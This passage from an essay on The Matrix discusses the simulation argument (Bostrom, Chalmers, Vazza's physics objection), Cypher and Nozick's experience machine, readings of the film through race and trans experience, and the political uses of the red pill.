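The brains of Bostrom's simulated people are part of the program, so a red pill could not wake these people in bodies outside it. The character in *The Matrix* whose situation most resembles theirs is Agent Smith, who is entirely a program. Bostrom thinks simulated brains would be more efficient than "pink gooey pods", and Chalmers agrees that the simulation argument fits the film's kind of simulation less well, because real brains need upkeep and nobody would bother to connect billions of them.

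In the newspaper article *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2003) calls the film's scenario "ridiculous" because the machines keep human brains in tanks just to produce power. The energy figures support his objection. Yet he subtitled the article as an explanation of why the probability "that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High", and he used the film's name in another title two years later.

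No evidence has turned up that the film inspired Bostrom's simulation argument, although it came out two years before the first version of his paper, which he dates to May 2001. In the FAQ, Bostrom traces the argument to his doctoral work on probability and his interest in future technology. He had tried out a rough version on colleagues over coffee at conferences for a couple of years, and he found the final form one evening on the way to the gym at Yale. He doesn't mention the film, although a still of Morpheus and Neo is at the top of the page.

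There is better evidence that the film brought the argument an audience. Bostrom opens his newspaper article by crediting the film with getting "otherwise not-so-philosophical minds" to think about reality. Warner Bros. put essays by professional philosophers on the film's official website, including one that Chalmers wrote for the site. Hazlett (2006), in *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, recalls that by the end of 1999 teachers no longer had to explain the evil demon, because they could say "It's like in The Matrix". He adds that by 2006 most undergraduates had not seen the film. These are the impressions of people who were there, and nobody seems to have measured how many people met the simulation argument through the film.

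### False escapes and glitches

The argument casts doubt on Neo's escape. He has learned that at least one simulation exists, that it fooled him completely for his whole life, and that most people never leave it. Bostrom says that Neo should therefore be very reluctant to believe that he has escaped. The pod, the hovercraft and the gruel could all belong to a second simulation around the first. Fans began to suspect this after *The Matrix Reloaded*, in which Neo stops a group of machines with his mind while supposedly in the real world. The Wachowskis ruled it out in the third film, but Neo himself has no such assurance.

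The rebels have one way of detecting changes to the Matrix. Neo sees a black cat walk past a doorway, then sees it happen again. Trinity tells him that déjà vu is a glitch that happens when the machines change something. Since the film came out, people have reported glitches to Bostrom, including one man who saw flickering pixels in his bathroom mirror. Bostrom answers that illusions, mental illness and bad memory would produce such reports whether or not we live in a simulation. Anyone able to simulate conscious people could also prevent glitches, rewind a few seconds and try again, or edit the memory of whoever had noticed.

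This is convincing about the bathroom mirror, but it makes the simulation hypothesis too hard to disprove. If the simulators can erase any awkward observation, a smoothly running world is no evidence against them. Bostrom replies that indirect evidence still counts. If we found that nearly every advanced civilisation destroys itself, the first of his three options would become more likely and the simulation hypothesis less so. If humans began running ancestor simulations, the opposite would happen.

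### Vazza's objection from physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tried to refute the hypothesis with physics. A computer must obey physical laws. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold. Vazza used these two limits to estimate the energy that three simulations would need, each run from a universe like ours.

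A complete copy of the visible universe would need around 10<sup>30</sup> times as much energy as the visible universe contains. A complete copy of the Earth would need about as much as you would get by converting an entire star cluster into energy, and roughly the same again for each step forward in time.

The cheapest option is a blurred Earth. Vazza lets the simulators skip any detail too fine for existing experiments to detect. He sets the limit with neutrinos, particles that can fly straight through the planet, because detectors have recorded some with so much energy that a grid coarser than about 10<sup>-21</sup> centimetres could not reproduce them. Loading this Earth into memory would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Running it is the problem. Even a black hole, the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, would need between about 1.3 million and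 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but that is a slip in converting his own number of seconds.)

In the published version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Vazza writes that his analysis "conclusively shows the impossibility of a 'Matrix' scenario". Bostrom replied that critiques of this kind "miss the point" because a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it, and the program can fill in details when somebody checks. In his 2003 paper, he had already called simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level infeasible and said a simulation could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

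Vazza and Bostrom estimate the computation needed for very different things. Vazza's low-resolution Earth would take roughly 10<sup>82</sup> operations per second, while Bostrom allows at most 10<sup>36</sup> in total for every thought anyone has ever had. On Bostrom's approach, a simulation would not need to model a neutrino's journey through the planet, only produce a believable reading on the detector.

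Vazza anticipated this objection. He accepts that physics can't exclude a simulation of one person's experience, but he thinks that many people comparing their experiments would need a consistent shared world, which would soon grow into his resource-intensive simulation of Earth. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his paper in the same journal, and an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that he asserts this growth without demonstrating it. That criticism is fair, because he doesn't calculate the resources the shared world would need. But Bostrom doesn't give a detailed estimate of what it would take to keep billions of people's observations consistent for centuries either. On social media, Vazza (2026) joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and said that he stood by his result.

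The "Matrix scenario" that Vazza rules out is far more demanding than the one in *The Matrix*. Edge and Brown observe in their essay that the films show only a city and some mountains. The brains are also real, so the machines need to supply only sensory input, which Bostrom puts at no more than about 100 million bits a second for each person.

### Why Neo has hair

If we were in a simulation after all, the sceptic would say that most of our beliefs were false. Chalmers disagrees. His Matrix Hypothesis is that I am, and have always been, in a matrix, an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. He argues that this amounts to a claim about what the world is made of, which he calls the Metaphysical Hypothesis. It has three parts:

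- Computation underlies physics, so that beneath the smallest particles there is a level of bits.
- Beings outside our space and time created our space and time and everything in them.
- Our minds are also outside physical space and time, but they exchange signals with it.

Some scientists believe that computation underlies physics, many religious people believe that a creator outside the physical world made it, and Descartes believed something like the claim that our minds are outside physical space but interact with it. None of them concluded that there are no tables. Chalmers combines the three claims and adds that the world's creators designed the computation to simulate a world. The combined hypothesis exactly describes life in a matrix, and tables still exist in it. They are made of something unexpected, as they also turned out to be when physicists discovered quantum mechanics.

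For example, Neo is right when he thinks "I have hair" at the start of the film, even though his body in the pod is bald. He learned the word "hair" inside the Matrix, from what he saw on people's heads there, so the word refers to a pattern in a computer, and he has hair of that kind. Likewise, the boy who tells Neo that "there is no spoon" is mistaken, because there is a virtual spoon.

The reasoning works only for people who have always lived in a simulation. Someone who was plugged in yesterday and now thinks he is in Las Vegas is wrong, because he learned the name from the real city. Chalmers also allows that if the film's simulation began recently, its inhabitants have false beliefs about the past. Neo would then probably be wrong about the twentieth century, though still right that he has hair.

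An obvious objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't get anybody wet. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could also be what underlies the real one. He adds that if a computation did underlie our world, it would not matter what ran it or whether somebody had built it as a simulation. A weather model on a laptop is still only a model, because no one's experiences are connected to it in the right way.

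The first step is the most open to objection, because we seem to know what space is, and nothing inside a computer is laid out like a street. Chalmers replies that physicists already consider theories in which space arises from something that isn't spatial, and none of them would conclude from such a theory that streets don't exist. This is a good reply, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure that we grasp the nature of space directly.

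Hazlett has an objection closer to the film. Suppose a traveller comes home with a drawing of an animal he has made up. He deceives the people he shows it to, even if they have seen animals only in his drawings. The film's machines likewise copied the world of 1999 to deceive people, and Hazlett thinks this intention makes the simulation a deception. Chalmers later answered a similar point from the philosopher Susan Schneider by saying that an intention to deceive can fail. In his view, if the machines believe they have fooled people about whether tables exist, the machines have made a philosophical mistake.

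Chalmers has the stronger argument about tables and hair. People take the traveller's drawing as a report about something elsewhere, whereas Neo's hair is just the thing he combs. But the machines also hide the war, the pods and their own existence, and they do deceive people about these.

### Cypher's steak

Cypher knows about all of them and wants to go back. Over dinner with Smith in the Matrix, he says he knows his steak doesn't exist, but after nine years he has realised that ignorance is bliss. He wants to be important in his new life, "like an actor".

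The scene resembles the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine can give you any life you like, and once inside you will believe that it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse it, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them.

Cypher's choice is a poor test of whether people value contact with reality. Someone who enters Nozick's experience machine gives up an ordinary life, while Cypher would be leaving a miserable one on the losing side of a war. A person could make the same choice as Cypher and still value contact with reality a great deal.

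The Matrix also differs from Nozick's experience machine. Chalmers describes life in Nozick's machine as a scripted film, in which the operators have to control your choices to keep you to the plot. In the Matrix, people make their own decisions, and most of the people they meet are also plugged in and have minds of their own. Chalmers thinks a simulated life like this could be roughly as good as the same life outside, but would be much worse if everybody else in it had no mind. On his view, Cypher is also wrong to say that his steak doesn't exist, because it is a real thing made of bits.

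Cypher's particular request is less innocent. He asks for wealth and fame, and having these arranged in advance makes his new life more like the preprogrammed one in Nozick's experience machine. In exchange, he betrays Morpheus and kills several of his crewmates, which would be just as wrong if the restaurant where he makes the deal were real.

In the book that Hazlett reviewed, the philosopher James Pryor also objects to the lack of political freedom in the Matrix. The sleepers may have real friends, real work and, if Chalmers is right, real physical objects around them, but the machines decide what kind of world they live in and can change it overnight. Cypher's new life would depend on the machines keeping a promise that he has asked them to make him forget.

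## Readings of the film through race and trans experience

In his complaint about political freedom, Pryor treats the machines as a government. Many critics go further and treat them as stand-ins for people. They read the Matrix as a human society where people are told who they are and where they belong, and Smith as the official who enforces this. These readings hardly depend on whether a computer could run such a society.

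### Race on screen

Morpheus tells Neo that he is a slave, born "into bondage" like everyone else. Morpheus is Black, and the Agents are white men. Cunningham (2003), in *Stalling Zion*, notes that everyone who represents the law in the film is white. He counts nine people on Morpheus's ship: four white, two Black, one Polynesian, and two (Neo and the operator, Tank) who may be of mixed descent, which would give the crew a narrow non-white majority. *NeoSlaves*, a 2004 essay on slavery in American horror and fantasy films, describes Black men as the majority of the rebels, which is wrong even if Tank counts as Black. But Morpheus commands the ship, and the rebels take their prophecies from a Black woman, the Oracle, who lives inside the Matrix.

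The most pointed scene is Morpheus's capture. He tackles Smith in a bathroom and tells him, "You all look the same to me", which reverses an old white insult and is also literally true of the Agents. Smith beats him to the floor, then says "Take him" to riot police who have been watching from the doorway. The camera looks down as they club him. Both essays connect this with the 1991 video, shot from a balcony, of Los Angeles police beating a Black motorist, Rodney King. American television had shown the video repeatedly, and riots followed in 1992 when a jury acquitted the officers, so few American viewers in 1999 could have missed the likeness.

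Cunningham also hears Nazi talk about Jews and the Nazis' pseudo-scientific sorting of people by race in Smith's "virus" speech. Smith delivers the speech to a Black man in chains. A friend of Cunningham's found the interrogation deeply disturbing but couldn't say why, and these associations seem a good explanation.

Cunningham's main argument is that the machines rebuilt racial division on purpose after their first, happy Matrix failed. He draws on the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century and that Michel Foucault later used as a picture of modern power. Its cells form a ring around a watchtower, and the walls between them stop the prisoners from plotting together. Cunningham thinks racial division works like those walls, because people who are busy resenting one another won't ask who built the city. On the ship, where the machines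 can't reach, people of different races work together without fuss.

He admits that the model fits imperfectly. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know someone may be watching, but the sleepers don't know this. He also grants that the film contains no open racial conflict, although his theory says such conflict holds the system up. And Smith says that people need misery, but he doesn't mention a need to divide them. A simpler explanation is that the machines copied a late-1990s city, including its inequality. The Oracle lives in a graffiti-covered housing project, while the business district is full of white office workers. If Smith's "peak of your civilization" looks like that, the film comments on race whether or not the machines meant to divide people.

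### A Black mentor and a hero who looks white

*NeoSlaves* finds the same images but is much more critical of them. It argues that the film applies the line "you are a slave" to everyone, uses the history of Black Americans to make the line hurt, and then centers the story on a hero who looks white. Morpheus resembles Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and became a leading abolitionist, yet his role is to prepare Neo. The essay calls this a new minstrelsy, after the shows in which white performers wore blackface.

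*NeoSlaves* rests part of its case on who gets hurt, saying that Neo suffers little while the camera lingers on Morpheus's bruises. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the film, in which Agents seal Neo's mouth shut, put a living device into his stomach, and shoot him dead. But the film does not model his suffering on a famous act of racial violence.

Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo, has Chinese and Hawaiian ancestry on his father's side. Cunningham thinks this matters to the story because Neo fits none of the categories the machines use to sort people, and so can break them. *NeoSlaves* replies, in effect, that the film never mentions his ancestry and most viewers will take him for white. It is probably right about what audiences saw in 1999, since the character is named Thomas Anderson and has a respectable office job.

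Will Smith turned down the part of Neo. In 2019 he recalled that the filmmakers had been considering Val Kilmer for Morpheus if he accepted. With that cast, a white Morpheus would have told a Black Neo that he was born a slave, and the scene would probably have been changed. The parallel with Douglass, at least, therefore owes a good deal to the casting.

In *Cinethetic Racism* (2009), the sociologist Matthew Hughey studies what critics call the "magical Negro", a Black character, usually poor, whose special powers serve to rescue a white one. He sampled 500 of the 5,535 films that Hollywood released between 1996 and 2007, found 20 with such a character, and added six more from the same series. *The Matrix* is one of those six, and the character is the Oracle.

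Hughey went through each of the 26 films in 30-second segments and marked which of ten themes appeared, including folk wisdom, magic and moral lessons for white people. *The Matrix* got 136 marks, ranking fourteenth. *The Legend of Bagger Vance*, in which a Black caddie helps a white golfer recover his swing and rebuild his life, got 353. A second coder agreed with Hughey 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the theme.

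That agreement shows that two people applied the labels in the same way, but the labels could still be wrong, and some fit poorly. The Oracle smokes and bakes cookies in her kitchen, which reminds Hughey of a "welfare queen", the American slur for a poor Black mother living on benefits. Kristin Corry, writing for Vice in 2021, saw a grandmother in the same kitchen. Hughey also expects such characters to vanish once they have done their work, because a lasting friendship would upset the racial order, but the Oracle is still there in the last scene of the third film, after Neo has gone.

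Corry asks whether the Black characters in *The Matrix* ever deal with one another without a white character present. They don't, because Neo or Trinity is always there, and she concedes that the Black characters' main function is to help Neo. She likes the film anyway. She argues that calling Neo a white saviour undervalues Morpheus, who built the resistance and chose Neo for it, and that a man who passes for white is a sensible choice for getting inside a white system. She also notes that Black actors play Tank and his brother Dozer, the only two people on the ship who were born free. She reads the film as Afrofuturism, a tradition that imagines Black people in the future, and often free.

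The media scholar Lisa Nakamura argues, according to *Review of Digitizing Race by Lisa Nakamura*, that white men in the trilogy have direct contact with computers while people of colour work at a distance, through older equipment. Tank, who works at a keyboard while Neo is inside the Matrix, fits this pattern. The reviewer objects that Morpheus starts out with more mastery of the Matrix than anyone else. Cypher is another counterexample, since he is white and also has to read the code on a monitor. Nakamura's contrast between the white Smith and the Black Morpheus is more convincing. The film associates Blackness with coolness and vitality, and whiteness with office life. This flatters Black people in a way, but it still assigns qualities by race.

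### Did the Wachowskis mean it?

A University of Arizona dissertation, *Race and the Matrix Movie Trilogy* (2006), argues that the trilogy deliberately criticises white supremacy, citing the number of casting choices and plot turns that fit this reading. Such a pattern does suggest a purpose, though critics who look for a pattern across three long films will usually find one. *NeoSlaves* criticises the Wachowskis for avoiding the subject in public. However, they cast Cornel West, one of America's best-known scholars of race, as a member of Zion's council in the sequels, which suggests that they had race in mind.

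The best evidence for reading the film through race is in "The Second Renaissance", the *Animatrix* short about the war, in which the machines begin as humanity's servants. A robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, stands trial, and is sentenced to be destroyed. With its digits read as letters, the robot's name spells "Bigger". *NeoSlaves* connects it with Bigger Thomas, the young Black man in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son* (1940) who kills a white woman and is sentenced to death. No confirmation from the Wachowskis has turned up, but the name and plot match so closely that coincidence seems unlikely.

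The trial shows that the racial parallel was deliberate, at least in this short. The prosecution argues that the robots were "a subordinate and inferior class". *NeoSlaves* compares this to a Georgia judgment of 1853, but the words come almost unchanged from *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. Riots follow, as does a "Million Machine March", named after the Million Man March of Black Americans in 1995.

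The machines represent different sides of slavery at different points in the story, so no single reading of them fits all the films. They are the slaveholders in *The Matrix*, where they look like white policemen, but the slaves in the backstory. If they represented slaves throughout, the story would show freed slaves going on to enslave everyone else, which was a common fear among slaveholders and surely not what the Wachowskis meant.

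### Switch and the trans reading

Cunningham points out that people keep their race when they enter the Matrix. Morpheus explains that a person appears there as a "residual self image", a projection of how the mind sees itself. The Wachowskis once planned a character who would change sex when entering the Matrix.

Lilly Wachowski said in a 2020 video for Netflix that Switch, one of Morpheus's crew, would have been a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix. In the finished film, Belinda McClory plays Switch in both, and the character's name is the only trace of the idea.

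Both directors are trans women. Lana Wachowski came out publicly in 2012 and Lilly in 2016, long after the trilogy, and by then trans viewers had begun to recognise themselves in it. In a video, Lilly said she was glad people knew that the trans meaning was "the original intention", and that the corporate world had not been ready for it. Vice summarised her as saying that the film was an allegory about transgender identity and a "desire for transformation". Her own account was less definite, since she also said that she didn't know "how present my transness was" in her mind during the writing, and that the film's longing for change came from a closeted point of view.

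Much in the film fits a trans reading. Neo chose his own name. Smith tells him that only one of his two lives has a future, and keeps calling him "Mr. Anderson" to the end. Trans people call this deadnaming, which means using a name that someone has given up. When Smith pins him in front of an oncoming train in a subway station and says goodbye to "Mr. Anderson," Neo answers, "My name is Neo," and breaks free.

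It has been hard to see that scene in quite the same way since 2012, when Lana Wachowski accepted an award from the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay and trans rights organisation. In her speech, she described going to a train platform as a teenager, intending to kill herself, and staying alive because a stranger would not look away from her. She was talking about her life rather than explaining the film, and the fight in front of the train need not have an autobiographical source.

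Morpheus describes the feeling that brought Neo to him as "a splinter in your mind", a lifelong sense that something is wrong with the world. To many trans viewers this sounds like gender dysphoria, the distress of living as a sex that doesn't feel like one's own. It would sound just as familiar to a teenager losing his religion. Most of the film's other details also fit the trans reading well, but not exclusively. Closeted gay people, hackers and Superman also have secret lives and second names. Switch is especially important to the trans reading because other readings do little to explain her.

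In *Females* (2019), Andrea Long Chu links the red pill to Premarin, a common oestrogen tablet of the 1990s, which was maroon. The parallel is appealing, but it is probably the weakest evidence for a trans reading. The pill in the film is a clear, bright capsule. Neo takes it once, and Morpheus says it is part of a program for tracing where his body is, whereas a trans woman usually takes oestrogen for years to change hers. The Wachowskis could also have taken the idea from *Total Recall* (1990), in which a doctor offers the hero a red pill as a symbol of his wish to return to reality.

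In *Lana and Lilly Wachowski: Sensing Transgender* (2018), Cáel Keegan relies less on codes of this kind and more on how the films make an audience perceive things. Neo senses that the world is wrong before he has any proof, and he has to learn to see and move differently before he can live outside its rules. This reading doesn't depend on the colour of a pill, but it is broad enough to fit many films about waking up.

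The film's basic premise poses a problem for the trans reading. In *The Matrix*, truth lies in the physical body in the pod, and the self that a person shows inside the simulation is an illusion. Someone hostile to trans people could likewise claim that their identities are fantasies and only their bodies are real. Switch would have undermined that argument, because her true self would have appeared only inside the Matrix. She would also have undermined the film's own premise, in which everything good about waking up depends on the Matrix being false. Perhaps the allegory was never fully consistent, as Lilly's word "closeted" suggests, since people in the closet do not usually work out exact symbols for what they are hiding.

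Lilly Wachowski is one of two people who could know what she and her sister were thinking in the 1990s, and she says she isn't sure. People also tend to remember the past as more coherent than it was, and by 2020 she had heard for years from trans fans who loved the film. The sisters' silence in 1999 is only weak evidence against a trans intention, because a closeted director had every reason to keep quiet. Her account of the character Switch is stronger evidence than her phrase "original intention", because it describes a decision about the script that an early draft could confirm.

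The film's meaning is a separate question from its makers' intention. The critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that an author's intention is not the standard for judging a work, and most people apply some version of this when a director announces a hidden meaning that nobody can find in the film. With The Matrix, viewers found the trans meaning before a director announced it. Lilly told an awards audience in 2016 that looking back at the sisters' work in light of their being trans was a reminder that "art is never static". If that is right, her statement about the film's meaning strengthens the trans reading but doesn't rule out Cunningham's or Corry's.

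### The red pill in politics

It doesn't get rid of the readings she hates, either. King and Leonard (2006), in *Racing the Matrix*, examined what reviewers, academics and people online had said about race in the trilogy and found two main interpretations, one multiculturalist and the other white nationalist. So the far right had claimed the films within a few years of their release. (King and Leonard think that both camps, for all their differences, ended up reworking white supremacy.)

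The film's red pill became a common political emblem. In 2007 the American blogger Curtis Yarvin offered readers "ten red pills" against democracy, which he wanted to replace with something closer to monarchy. In 2012 a forum called The Red Pill opened on Reddit, where men told one another that feminism had deceived them and that women really held the power. "Redpilled" then spread across the far right as a word for converts, including converts to racism and antisemitism.

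Any group that believes the public has been fooled can adopt the film's story, because the choice between the pills leaves open what the truth is. It requires only the belief that most people are asleep and a few are brave enough to wake. Morpheus also teaches Neo that anyone who is not one of the rebels is one of the enemy, since an Agent can take over anyone still connected to the Matrix at any moment. In the film this follows from how the software works, but people have long used the same idea in real life to excuse cruelty.

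In May 2020 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers to "take the red pill", and Ivanka Trump replied that she had taken it. Lilly Wachowski swore at both of them. Lana's answer came in *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), which she directed without her sister. Neo is now a games designer who has turned his memories of the first film's events into a hit game. His colleagues offer theories of what the game is about, including "trans politics" and "crypto-fascism". A young rebel tells him that the Matrix took his story and made it trivial, and that it "weaponizes every idea".

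Lilly returned to the subject in 2025, on the comedian Caleb Hearon's podcast. She said that right-wing ideology "appropriates absolutely everything", and that some theories about the films make her want to shout that they are wrong. But she also said that she has to let the work go. An author can hardly welcome viewers who see her own life in the film and then forbid other interpretations. Still, the plot supports her objection, because the men of the Reddit forum wanted women back in their old place, and Smith, the villain of *The Matrix*, is the character who insists that everyone has a proper place.
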